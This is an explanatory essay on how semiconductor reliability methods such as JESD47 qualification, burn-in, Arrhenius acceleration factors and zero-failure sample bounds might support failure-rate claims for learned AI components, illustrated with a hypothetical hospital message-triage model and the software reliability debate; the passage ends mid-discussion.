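# Semiconductor reliability testing as a model for assuring learned AI components

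## How are chips qualified, and what is the question for learned components?

Semiconductor reliability testing means stressing a sample of chips, usually for some weeks, to learn how a much larger number will hold up over years of service. The usual form is qualification, a fixed set of tests that a part must pass before its maker sells it for a stated use. The maker runs a few hundred units hot in ovens and may sell millions based on the results.

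The question is whether methods of this kind can also support claims about learned components. A learned component is a part of a deployed system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image classifier or a language model. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that turns an input into an output. For a learned component, engineers set up a general structure with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it is very hard to work out from the numbers, so estimating how often the component will go wrong depends heavily on testing.

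Suppose a group of hospitals uses a model that reads 100,000 patient messages a day and marks the urgent ones so that a nurse sees those first. A failure is an urgent message that the model leaves unmarked. Marking a harmless message as urgent wastes a nurse's time but does not count as a failure in this example. The vendor wants to promise fewer than one failure per million messages, or fewer than one every ten days, and the hospitals want to know how much they can trust that promise.

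### Failure rates, kinds of failure and calibrated claims

The failure rate, which statisticians also call the hazard rate, is the chance of failure per unit of exposure among items that have not yet failed. The unit of exposure can be an hour for a chip, a mile for a car, or a message for the hospital model. Chips fail so rarely that engineers measure their failure rate in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. A million chips running for 1,000 hours accumulate a billion device-hours, so at one FIT engineers would expect one failure.

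Engineers also classify failures by cause. A random failure has a physical cause and occurs in individual units at unpredictable times. For example, one chip's insulation may break down while its neighbour on the same board runs for another ten years. A systematic failure comes from a design flaw that every copy shares, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a chip's designers make a mistake in its multiplication circuit, every copy returns the same wrong product for the same pair of numbers, regardless of the chip's age.

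The hospital model seems to fail systematically. If it misreads a certain phrasing of chest pain, every copy will too. Most of the chip methods, however, were developed for random failures, and much of the difficulty in applying them to the model comes from this mismatch.

Assurance is calibrated when the stated confidence in its claims matches how often such claims prove true. If a vendor makes a hundred separate claims at 90% confidence, about ninety should be true. A claim that a component fails on at most one message in a hundred can be calibrated and still be too weak to be useful to a hospital.

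### The bathtub curve and its causes

As a large batch of chips ages, its failure rate often follows a bathtub curve. The rate drops steeply at first, stays level for a long time, and rises at the end. Not every product follows this curve, and a maker needs failure records from many units in service to tell where a product is on it.

Defective units cause the early drop in the failure rate. A particle of dust in the factory can leave a wire too narrow or an insulating layer too thin, and the chip then works when shipped but fails within weeks. Suppose 10,000 chips include 100 weak ones, and each weak chip has a one-in-ten chance of failing in any week. About ten fail in the first week. After ten weeks, about 35 weak chips remain, and three or four fail per week. The failure rate has fallen by almost two-thirds because most of the weak chips have already failed, even though no chip has improved.

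Chance events cause most failures during the years when the failure rate is level. A static discharge or a surge on the supply line can hit a chip of any age, so the risk depends little on age. Radiation can flip a stored bit without doing lasting damage. Some slow-acting manufacturing defects also cause failures during these years.

The final climb is wear. Five wear mechanisms appear in JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), the basic qualification standard of the chip industry's main standards body, which engineers usually call by its number, JESD47:

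- Electromigration: the current in a thin wire pushes metal atoms along until a gap opens or a bulge touches the next wire.
- Time-dependent dielectric breakdown: the electric field across a transistor's insulating layer creates tiny flaws, which eventually join into a conducting path.
- Hot carrier injection: fast-moving electrons lodge in the insulator and shift the voltage at which the transistor switches.
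- Bias temperature instability: a voltage held on a warm transistor traps charge and slowly makes the transistor harder to switch.
- Stress migration: mechanical tension between materials that shrank differently on cooling pulls metal atoms away and opens voids, even with no current.

All five act on sound chips as well as flawed ones. A chip with no defect at all will get there in the end.

Burn-in exploits the early part of the curve. The maker runs new units under heat and voltage for some hours or days before shipment, so that the weak ones fail in the factory and customers receive chips already close to the flat part. IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025) describes burn-in as a short form of the high-temperature operation that makers use for qualification. Military buyers require it for every unit. According to a NASA-published comparison of military and automotive rules, burn-in for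 the space-grade class lasts 240 hours at 125 °C, and no more than 5% of a lot may fail. Burn-in also ages the good chips, so running it too long uses up their service life. Because it only separates weaker units from stronger ones, it can't screen out a flaw that every unit shares.

### A qualification under JESD47

The maker first considers how the chip will be used. JEDEC wrote the standard mainly for commercial and industrial environments, and cautions that it may not suit military equipment, electronics under a car's bonnet, or aircraft bays without climate control. The maker must also consider whether the new chip might fail in ways the tests don't anticipate, and whether the stress might cause failures that would never occur in service. If either looks likely, JEDEC recommends against running the test as written and asks for a study of the failure mechanism first.

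The sample should contain roughly equal numbers of units from at least three nonconsecutive lots, a lot being a batch that goes through the factory together. Testing 231 chips from one good week would reveal little about chips made in a bad week. To resemble what customers will receive, the units must also come from the same site and process as the chips for sale and go through every production step, including burn-in if the product gets it.

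In the central test, high-temperature operating life, 77 units from each of the three lots run for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at 125 °C or more, measured at the transistors, and at the highest rated voltage or above. None may fail. Heat speeds up many of the processes that kill chips, which is how six weeks can stand in for years of milder use. Other tests go after other weaknesses, and the 2018 edition sets these among its requirements:

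| Test | Stress | Sample | Duration and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature operating life | 125 °C or more, chip running at maximum voltage | 3 lots of 77 | 1,000 hours, 0 failures |
| Early-life failure rate | 125 °C or more, chip running at maximum voltage | depends on the target | 48 to 168 hours, pass mark depends on the sample |
| High-temperature storage | 150 °C | 3 lots of 25 | 1,000 hours, 0 failures |
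| Temperature and humidity | 85 °C, 85% relative humidity, maximum voltage | 3 lots of 25 | 1,000 hours, 0 failures |
| Temperature cycling | swings between −55 °C and +125 °C | 3 lots of 25 | 700 cycles, 0 failures |

The early-life test covers the left-hand end of the bathtub curve. It is short but needs many more units. To support a claim of at most 1,000 failures per million at 60% confidence, the maker must test 916 units without a failure. A claim of at most 100 per million requires 9,163 units.

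When JEDEC rewrote the standard in the 2000s, it reduced the sample sizes for many tests that provoke wear. It kept the traditional 77 units per lot only for the operating-life test and for the endurance of memory chips, where defects contribute significantly to the failures. Wear affects every unit, so a few dozen will show it, but a defect may be present in only one unit out of several hundred, and a small sample will probably miss it. For the five wear mechanisms, JEDEC relies on separate data about the fabrication process. The maker gathers these data when introducing a new technology or a relevant new material and need not gather them again for every chip.

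A unit fails when it no longer meets its specification after the stress. How the maker responds to failures matters as much as how many there are. In its clause on changed products, JEDEC asks the maker to analyse a representative sample of the failed units, find the root cause and show that the correction works. The maker may also discount a failure whose cause is unrelated to the test conditions. For example, Texas Instruments' *PCN20251015000.2A Notification* (2025) attributes a cracked chip to the automated handler, which had probably damaged a unit that was not sitting correctly. Discounting such a failure is sensible because handling damage in the test laboratory has no bearing on service life. However, the maker must judge which failures count, and that judgement is only as good as its understanding of how chips break.

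onsemi's *Final Product/Process Change Notification* (2024) gives an example of a clean result. The company issued it when it moved the source of a small logic chip to a factory in Taiwan. None of 231 units failed in 1,008 hours at 125 °C, and none of 2,400 failed in a 48-hour early-life test.

JEDEC keeps revising the document, and the current edition replaced the 2022 edition in August 2025. The operating-life test has been fairly stable. The 2009 and 2018 editions both used three lots of 77, 1,000 hours and the same minimum temperature.

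### What AEC-Q100 adds for cars

Ford, Chrysler and GM-Delco created the Automotive Electronics Council in 1994, according to the *Fact Sheet Compendium* of ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association. The council's standard for integrated circuits, AEC-Q100, drew on earlier automotive recommendations and on American military standards from the 1960s. It keeps the 231 units and the 1,000 hours, and sets the stress according to where in the car the chip will sit. Grade 3 covers ambient temperatures from −40 °C to +85 °C. Grade 0 goes up to +150 °C, and its life test runs at that temperature.

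Other requirements also get stricter from Grade 3 to Grade 0. A 2017 table in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis lists 500 temperature cycles between −55 °C and +125 °C for Grade 3, and 2,000 cycles up to +150 °C for Grade 0. The early-life test always uses three lots of 800 units, which explains onsemi's 2,400. After the life test, the maker checks the units at room, high and low temperatures, because a damaged chip may still work at one temperature and fail at another.

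AEC-Q100 also takes some account of the particular application. Its 2014 revision has an appendix on mission profiles, which describe the temperatures and loads a part will meet over its life. ZVEI's *Robustness Validation Semiconductor* (2015) explains when the standard tests are enough for an application, when the maker should run them longer, and when it should instead use robustness validation to find the margin between the specified conditions and the point where the part breaks.

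Suppliers do AEC-Q100 testing themselves, and no outside body certifies the results. The Automotive Electronics Council's *Failure Mechanism Based Stress Test Qualification for Integrated Circuits* (2014) added a definition to make clear that AEC-Q100 "certification" does not exist. According to Parmenter's *A Guide To Using AEC-Q Components In Mil/Aero Applications* (2026), the military system has third-party certification and burn-in of every unit, while carmakers treat burn-in as optional and rely on tight control of production. Parmenter adds that large automotive customers often audit and score their suppliers. Trust in an AEC-Q100 part therefore rests on that supervision as well as on the test report.

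### What a pass proves

The three lots of 77 make 231 units, one more than the minimum needed for the maker to state, if every unit passes, with 90% confidence that at most 1% of the product's units are defective. If a share *p* of units would fail the test, a unit drawn at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such units all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 230, this is 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.099. A product with 1% defective units would therefore pass less than one time in ten, and a worse product would pass even less often. With 229 units, the probability at 1% defective would be slightly above one in ten.

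Engineers call this a zero-failure test, in which the maker passes only if nothing fails, and the sample size determines an upper bound on the fraction of defective units at a given confidence level. In JEDEC's table, 231 units without a failure show at most 1.0% defective at 90% confidence, or at most 0.4% at 60%. The 0.4% figure rests on the same evidence, but the maker accepts a larger chance of being wrong. A test with a larger sample can also allow some failures. JEDEC's table allows three among 668 units for the same 1% bound at 90% confidence.

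The 90% means that at most one in ten products with too many defective units will pass the test. This is not yet calibrated assurance in the full sense, because it does not follow that nine in ten products that pass are good. If a maker submitted only products with 1.1% defective units, about 8% of those products would pass, and the claim "at most 1%" would be false for every one that passed. How often a real maker's claims are true also depends on how good its products usually are, which it learns from long experience with the process and from the chips that customers return. A vendor with a new kind of component has less of this evidence.

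The bound is also loose, since 1% of a million chips is 10,000. It applies to the share of units that fail during the test, not to the failure rate per hour of service. To convert one to the other, the maker has to know how much normal use the stress represents and how the failures are spread over time. JEDEC states in the scope of the standard, and repeats in the 2022 edition, that projecting a failure rate usually takes larger samples than qualification requires. In a note reproduced in NASA's comparison, the automotive council calls 231 units "NOT sufficient" for judging defect levels in parts per million, and directs makers to process controls and to screens that remove suspect parts.

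Carmakers want fewer than ten failures per million chips. To show a rate of one per million with 90% confidence, a chip maker would have to stress about 2.3 million chips and see no failures. SAE, the engineering society behind many automotive standards, concluded in its 2007 revision of an older practice that extending "test-to-pass" to such levels would take too much money and time to be feasible. It also objected that engineers learn very little about how a part fails near its limits from a test that every part passes. Chip makers therefore reach low defect levels in good part by understanding failure mechanisms and controlling the factory, and the test of 231 units checks that knowledge but could not replace it.

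The calculation has another limit, which may be the most important one for learned components. It treats the 231 units as separate draws, any of which might be bad. That is reasonable for defects caused by specks of dust, but wrong for a design error, which all 231 units share. If the test program never exercises the faulty multiplication, the error goes undetected in every unit, and testing 231 chips gives no more information about it than testing one.

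If the vendor of the hospital model ran 231 copies for six weeks at 125 °C, it would be testing the servers. The copies all contain the same numbers, so the variation that matters is in the messages. The vendor could instead draw 230 messages at random from the hospitals' traffic, which at 100,000 messages a day is less than three and a half minutes' work for the model. If it found no failures, the chip maker's formula, taken at face value, would give the same bound of at most 1% at 90% confidence. That bound allows up to 1,000 missed emergencies a day. A longer test would lower it, if a message can take the place of a chip in the formula and next year's messages resemble the sample. A chip maker can defend the corresponding assumptions with physics.

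## Why can 1,000 hours of testing stand for nine years of use?

The standard life test uses heat to speed up the processes that ruin chips. Engineers calculate the effect with a formula that the chemist Svante Arrhenius found by experiment in the late 1800s. It gives them the acceleration factor, which is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing stands for. For a chip tested at 125 °C and used at 55 °C, they usually get a factor of about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing stand for about 78,000 hours of use, or just under nine years.

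### The Arrhenius formula

Atoms in a solid vibrate all the time, and now and then one has enough energy to break a bond or jump to a new place. The energy it needs is the activation energy, which engineers measure in electronvolts (eV). In a hotter chip, more atoms have that much energy at any moment, so the damage builds up sooner. For a process with activation energy *E*, the acceleration factor is

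AF = exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*ᵤ − 1/*T*ₛ)]

where *T*ᵤ is the temperature in use and *T*ₛ the temperature under stress, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin.

In kelvin, 55 °C and 125 °C are 328.15 K and 398.15 K, and their reciprocals differ by 0.000536. Dividing that by *k* gives 6.22. Chip makers commonly assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV, which makes the exponent 4.35 and the factor about 78. JEDEC gets 78.6 for the same example in a note to its life test, and the table in Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* gives 77; the differences are due to rounding. A hotter oven shortens the test considerably, with the factor in the same table rising from 8 at 85 °C to 258 at 150 °C.

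The activation energy matters even more than the oven temperature. For the same chips in the same six-week oven test, an activation energy of 0.5 eV lowers the acceleration factor to about 22, so the 1,000 hours stand for two and a half years of use. At 1.0 eV, the factor is about 500, and the 1,000 hours stand for 57 years.

*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) explains that the value used as the activation energy in the formula is usually not a true activation energy. A failure tends to involve several reactions, each with its own energy, and the formula describes the overall process only if one slow step controls its rate. In most applications, nobody can fully verify that. Experience with similar products narrows the range of plausible values but may leave it wide. For a glued power component meant for 50 °C, engineers expected a value between 0.4 and 0.6 eV,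 so a test at 120 °C could speed up failure by a factor of 13 to 46.

### From a clean test to a failure rate

The maker can use the acceleration factor to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from a passed test. The 231 units of the standard life test, running for 1,000 hours at a factor of 78, accumulate the equivalent of 18 million device-hours at 55 °C. If chips fail at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing no failure in *t* device-hours is e^(−*λt*). That chance is 10% when *λt* is 2.303, which gives an upper bound of 128 FIT at 90% confidence. At 60% confidence, *λt* is 0.916 and the bound is 51 FIT.

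If some units fail, makers use a more general version, which Analog Devices publishes as

failure rate = χ² / (2 × *N* × *H* × AF)

for *N* units and *H* hours. The value of χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the number of failures and the confidence level. One failure among the 231 units would raise the 90% bound from 128 to 216 FIT.

For a million chips that run all year, 128 FIT means about 1,100 failures a year. The true number may be far lower. When nothing fails, the bound depends on how much testing the maker did, so an almost perfect chip and a mediocre one that passes the same test get the same figure. This is why Analog Devices warns that small samples produce artificially high FIT rates. The assumed activation energy matters at least as much. At 90% confidence, the same test with no failures gives about 445 FIT with 0.5 eV and about 20 FIT with 1.0 eV. A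 FIT figure on a data sheet means little unless the maker also states the activation energy and the confidence level.

To show 10 FIT at 90% confidence, the maker would need to test about 2,950 units for the full 1,000 hours without a failure. Few makers would test that many units of one product, so they pool results across similar ones. Thirteen products that each pass with 231 units provide 3,003 units in total. JEDEC allows makers to pool qualification data within a family of components that share a fabrication process and design rules and have similar circuits. A new member of a qualified family may need only one lot instead of three. The pooled rate describes the family, so a customer who applies it to one product assumes that the product is no less reliable than the rest of the family. JEDEC still requires makers to test each device itself for resistance to static discharge and to latch-up,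 a short circuit that a disturbance can trigger inside the chip.

The calculation also treats all device-hours as interchangeable, so 231 chips running for nine years count the same as 2,079 chips running for one. That is reasonable on the flat part of the bathtub curve, but not once the chips begin to wear out. A test equivalent to nine years of use gives no information about the tenth year. JEDEC cautions that 1,000 hours may fall short of the life an application needs.

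### Laws for other stresses

Heat does little to speed up some kinds of failure, so engineers use other laws for those. Under the inverse power law for voltage, the acceleration factor is the ratio of the test voltage to the normal voltage, raised to an exponent. Escobar and Meeker give the example of an insulation designed for 120 volts per millimetre. Data from tests at higher voltages suggested an exponent of 9, so testing at 170 volts per millimetre would speed up failure by a factor of about 23. The factor would be about 11 if the exponent were 7, and about 46 if the exponent were 11.

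For temperature cycling, engineers use the Coffin–Manson law, where the factor is the ratio of the temperature swings, again raised to an exponent. The exponent is about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic around a chip. Suppose a chip's temperature swings by 60 degrees each day in service and by 180 degrees in each laboratory cycle. The 700 cycles of the standard test then stand for 6,300 days of use for the metal, or 17 years. For the plastic, they stand for 170,000 days, or about 470 years, which is too long to be a credible estimate. Black's equation for electromigration multiplies a power of the current density by the Arrhenius formula, and Peck's relationship for moisture uses a power of the relative humidity instead.

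The simplest way to accelerate a test is to use the product more often. A washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week would reach the same number of loads in about ten months at 112 loads a week. This works only if the higher pace does not change how the bearing wears, for instance by making it overheat.

Most of these laws have worked well as descriptions but have less theory behind them than their names suggest. Escobar and Meeker describe the inverse power law as generally considered empirical, meaning that engineers use it because it has fitted certain kinds of data over the years.

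### When the extrapolation holds

All of these laws extrapolate from tested conditions to untested ones. The maker has good grounds for extrapolating if it knows what makes the chips fail, if the same mechanism causes failures in the oven and in service, and if someone has fitted the law to failures of that kind. A clean qualification test can't establish any of this, because it produces no failures to examine.

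Fitting a law requires failures at several stress levels. In a study that Escobar and Meeker describe, engineers wanted to know whether an electronic device would meet its failure-rate target at 10 °C. None of 30 units failed at that temperature, but 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. The engineers could use the failure times to estimate how strongly temperature shortened the device's life, and so estimate the activation energy. If they had tested only at 10 °C, they would have had to assume a value for the activation energy.

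High-temperature testing can mislead when a product can fail in more than one way. Suppose that a chip's insulation breakdown has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and its corrosion 0.5 eV, and that at 125 °C breakdown proceeds ten times as fast as corrosion. At 55 °C breakdown is 500 times slower than at 125 °C, but corrosion is only 22 times slower, so corrosion is now more than twice as fast as breakdown. A laboratory that saw mostly breakdown failures and applied the factor of 500 would predict decades of life for chips that would fail from corrosion much sooner.

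Too much stress can also create failures that would never happen in use. Escobar and Meeker describe tests of an insulation for electromagnets at five voltage levels, the highest about seven times the design level. The results at the four lower levels followed the power law. At the highest, the samples failed in a new way, probably because they overheated, and the analysts left those results out. In tests of a light-emitting diode, engineers at first included the results from the harshest condition, where a new kind of failure had also appeared, and got physically impossible estimates of its life in normal use. The error was easy to notice because the estimates were impossible, but a plausible wrong estimate might have gone into the data sheet.

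Too much heat can also hide failures. JEDEC warns that storing chips above 180 °C may suppress stress migration, one of the five wear mechanisms. A maker that raised the temperature to shorten the test could make its chips seem more reliable than they are.

Even without a new kind of failure, the test data may not be enough to determine which law to use. In a study of springs, analysts estimated that 90% would last more than 900 million cycles under one assumed relationship between compression and life, but more than 84 million under another. The first relationship fitted the data better, but the analysts could not rule out the second. Escobar and Meeker add that test data usually contain no useful evidence about errors in the law near normal conditions, where customers will use the product.

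R. A. Evans wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of ten are not unreasonable but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". The chip industry's factor of 78 is well above ten. To reduce it to ten, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a maker would have to lower the oven to about 89 °C and run the test for nearly eleven months. Chip makers can partly answer Evans because they have studied the same few failure mechanisms for decades and can compare their predictions with the chips that customers return. A maker with a new material or a new kind of device has much less of this evidence.

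### Predictions from a handbook

For decades, many engineers also predicted failure rates without testing the product. They looked up each part's base failure rate in MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook, and multiplied it by factors for temperature, voltage, quality and environment. They then added up the results for all the parts to get a failure rate for the whole system.

*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix by Peter, Das and Pecht to a US National Academies report, collects comparisons of such predictions with actual results. For fourteen products, from hard disks to aircraft engine controls, the measured average time between failures ranged from about half to twelve times the predicted time. For a group of American defence systems, the predicted times were all too long, by factors of 1.2 to 218.

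The predictions were a poor guide even for choosing between products. In a 1987 test of army radios from nine vendors, two radios had the same prediction of 2,000 hours between failures, but one averaged 624 hours and the other 51. The best radio averaged 6,903 hours, although three others had higher predictions than it did.

Peter and colleagues blame the assumption of a constant failure rate and the lack of any link to the causes of failure. The handbook was also chronically out of date. When engineers extended its model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, they calculated an average of 13 seconds between failures. The handbook covered only failures caused by parts, which made up 22% of electronic system failures in one survey and 16% in another. Much of the rest came from design, manufacturing, software and management.

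The three critics picked their cases to support a rival approach, in which engineers model each failure mechanism separately. But the US Army came to a similar view and bars the handbook from its requests for bids, and one of the method's proponents conceded that it did not predict field reliability very well. In a 2008 survey, 80% of respondents were still using it. It was familiar and easy to apply, and it always produced a number.

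### Chips that pass their tests and still compute wrongly

In a more recent problem, which engineers call silent data corruption, some processors in data centres occasionally return a wrong result without a crash or any warning. These chips have all passed production testing, which checks every unit before shipment, whereas qualification tests only a sample. Production tests can rarely take more than a few minutes per chip.

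At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) that about 5,000 chips per million pass these tests with a manufacturing defect, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. The rate of silent corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. It is a lower bound because the tests that find such chips are incomplete.

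This is consistent with the qualification results. A share of 5,000 per million is 0.5%, which is within the 1% bound from a test of 231 units with no failures. A product with 0.5% defective chips would pass such a test almost one time in three, even if the test exposed every defect.

A count of bad chips doesn't give a failure rate. As a writer in Computer Architecture Today points out, "1 in 1000 chips" doesn't specify how often corruption happens, which depends on what the chips are running. Mitra and colleagues tested processors they already knew to be bad and measured a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days per chip.

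The newest published rate for a whole fleet comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language model training. GPUs are the processors that do most of this work. The team found 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs, or about 510 incidents and 370 faulty GPUs per billion GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident roughly every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training. The measured rate is probably somewhat below the true rate, because the system checked only a sample of some operations. It also fell during the study as the team removed faulty GPUs.

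Figures from Meta suggest a similar rate. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs and attributed about 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption. That is about 310 silent-corruption failures per billion GPU-hours.

Testing harder in the factory would catch some of these chips, but the faults are difficult to trigger. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics, which take hours, on eight machines with known faults and caught two. The company had already screened these machines with stress tests, so the easy cases were gone. One of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined made errors only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. On ordinary processors, whether an instruction fails depends heavily on the instructions that run just before it. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues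 (2026), in *ITHICA*, turned ordinary programs into tests by running instructions twice and comparing the results, and found 39% more defective servers than the programs' standard checks did. Only one of the defective servers they analysed produced errors when they tested a single instruction by itself.

Testing a chip in an oven does little to expose such a fault, because heat speeds up ageing but doesn't supply the particular numbers and sequence of instructions that trigger the error.

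It is unclear how much of the problem is due to ageing. Mitra and colleagues found that 29% of the chips they returned for analysis had deteriorated since passing the vendor's tests, despite burn-in. They attribute this to early-life defects because the chips failed long before they should have worn out. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found 25% of their faulty GPUs during burn-in before deployment and 40% about a year after deployment, and they blame gradual degradation from heavy use. Their sample was 23 GPUs, so the 40% is about nine. Silent faults may also begin long before anyone notices them. The two groups studied different hardware, so both explanations could be right.

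Data-centre operators have responded by continuing to test chips in service. Meta (2025) tests its entire fleet every 45 to 60 days. On one large platform, Google found only 12% of the defective machines during a few days of testing between installation and first use. It found the rest later through further tests, suspicious crashes and checks in its software.

### The hardware's share of a model's failures

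A learned component runs on chips like these, and it can give a wrong answer when a chip corrupts its arithmetic. Chip statistics do cover this share of its failures. Suppose the hospital model runs on eight GPUs day and night, about 70,000 GPU-hours a year. At ByteDance's rate, the hospitals could expect one incident of silent corruption in about 28 years. This is only a rough guide, because the rate comes from training and a model in service may stress the chips differently.

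The vendor's promise of fewer than one failure per million messages allows about 36 missed emergencies a year. Most incidents would use little of that allowance, because a wrong number in the calculation often leaves the final answer unchanged. But a badly damaged GPU that stayed in service could spoil many messages before anyone noticed. Zheng and colleagues found some GPUs that gave a wrong result every time they repeated the same work.

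However, the model can misread a phrase for chest pain even when the chip is working perfectly. The hospitals could distinguish a misreading from a chip fault by running the message again on another machine, where an error caused by the faulty chip would normally disappear but a misreading would recur.

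## Can a component that does not wear out have a failure rate?

The numbers inside the hospital model do not change unless somebody retrains it. If the model misreads a phrase for chest pain today, it misread the same phrase on its first day and will still misread it in ten years. Software engineers have argued for decades about whether a component that does not wear out can have a failure rate. It can, but the rate depends on both the model and the messages it receives, so the same model can fail hundreds of times as often at one hospital as at another.

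### The argument over software

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that engineers should not assign failure rates to most software. Software does not corrode or fatigue, and its copies do not vary as manufactured parts do. In their view, an engineer who wants a program's reliability to combine with the figures for mechanical parts should get the answer "1" or "0", because the program is either correct or not. Statistical testing assumes that every run has the same chance of success, which they consider unwarranted in most cases.

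One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. After the counter reaches its maximum of 65,535, the next run returns it to zero and the program gives a wrong output. A tester who watched 65,535 successful runs would have 90% confidence, by the formula for a zero-failure test, that at most about one run in 28,000 fails, even though the next run is certain to fail. In another example, a program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

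Littlewood takes the opposite view in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), accepting that software fails systematically but arguing that nobody can know when the next failure will come, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a flaw will next arrive. "Systematic" describes how a flaw produces a failure, but users care about when failures happen, which is uncertain for both software and chips. In a mailing-list reply to Tudor, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), Littlewood dated the first paper in this line of work to 1973.

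Records from large IBM systems, which Littlewood reproduces, show how much failure rates can differ between individual flaws. About a third of the flaws would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. The most active flaws, roughly 1% of the total, each caused a failure about every 19 months.

Standards bodies disagree on this question. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, states that meeting its requirements does not give a program a failure rate that safety assessors can use like a hardware rate. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as a program's structure or the number of defects found, because its drafters did not trust the available methods. This position is narrower than Daniels and Tudor's, because predicting reliability from development data is different from testing the running program. IEC 61508, a general standard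 for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing, and its Annex D lists how much failure-free use supports a given claim. In November 2026, IEC closed the vote on a new edition that adds explanation and examples to that annex.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, call the two positions "perfectionist" and "statistical" and work out when each is more useful. Suppose that airliners of one type will make 3.6 million flights. Even if their software fails on average only once in ten million flights, the chance that it never fails during those 3.6 million is about 70%. An engineer who is 90% sure that the software contains no dangerous flaw can put that chance at 90% or more. Bertolino and Strigini find such confidence plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for narrow claims that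 someone has proved or rigorously checked.

Nobody could reasonably be 90% sure that a model reading patients' messages will never miss an emergency. Such a model would almost certainly score 0 on Daniels and Tudor's scale, and so would one that misses a thousand times as many emergencies. The hospitals need a failure rate to tell the two models apart.

### How the mix of inputs determines the rate

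The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in actual service. With it, an engineer can define the probability that a component fails on its next input:

P(failure) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of inputs of kind *x*, *f*(*x*) is the chance that the component fails on such an input, and Σ means the sum over all kinds. If each *x* is one exact input and the program is fixed and always starts from the same state, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. The sum is then the share of inputs on which the program fails.

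Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017) explains this with an urn of balls. Each run of the program adds a ball labelled with the input, white if the output was right and black if it was wrong. Balls with the same input always have the same colour, so the program itself contributes no randomness. But the colour of a ball drawn blindly is still a matter of chance, and the odds depend on how many balls carry each input.

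Suppose the hospital model fails on 0.001% of messages in language A and on 2% of messages in language B, which was rare in its training data. If 0.1% of messages are in B, the failure probability is

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. If 30% are in B, it is

0.7 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.006

or about 6 in 1,000, which is 200 times as high. At 100,000 messages a day, the first group of hospitals would have three missed emergencies a day and the second about 600, with exactly the same model. Even in the first group, language B accounts for two of the three.

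A weak claim can remain true after such a change. If the vendor had tested 230 messages from the first group and claimed a failure rate of at most 1%, the claim would still be true for the second group, where the rate is 0.6%. A claim of at most 0.01% would be true for the first group, but the rate in the second is 60 times that limit.

The vendor could instead publish a separate rate for each language, and each hospital could work out its own overall rate. This works as long as a hospital's messages in each language resemble the ones the vendor tested, but a children's hospital and a cancer clinic may receive very different messages in the same language. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that nobody could yet test a program with one selection of inputs and use reliability models to predict how it would do with another. Separate rates avoid this problem only to the extent that the categories capture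 what makes messages hard for the model.

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying two measures used for chips, failure rate and mean time between failures, to AI systems, and applies its framework to status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Status data mostly show when a service was down or slow. The hospitals could use them to estimate how often the model will be unavailable, but not how often it will miss an emergency. For that they need a failure rate stated with its operational profile, much as a FIT figure must be stated with its activation energy.

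### Counters, leap days and hidden inputs

Two replies to Daniels and Tudor appeared in the same journal within months. One of them, *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022), goes through their examples one by one. (A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, like repeated tosses of one coin.) Ladkin responds to the example of the counter by saying that the tester must first define a trial, with a known starting state, an input, and an output that is either right or wrong. If the program starts afresh before every trial, in testing and in service, the counter never builds up and no trial depends on an earlier one. If the program keeps its memory in service, the simple formula does not apply.

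Daniels and Tudor accept the formula for a safety interlock that has no memory, so the two sides are close on this point. The counter example illustrates a condition of the method. It does less damage to the method than it first appears to, because over many cycles the program fails once in 65,536 runs, well within the tester's bound of one in 28,000. The bound holds as a long-run average but doesn't help predict the next run. For programs that have memory, Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, point to methods they explained in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for the European Space Agency.

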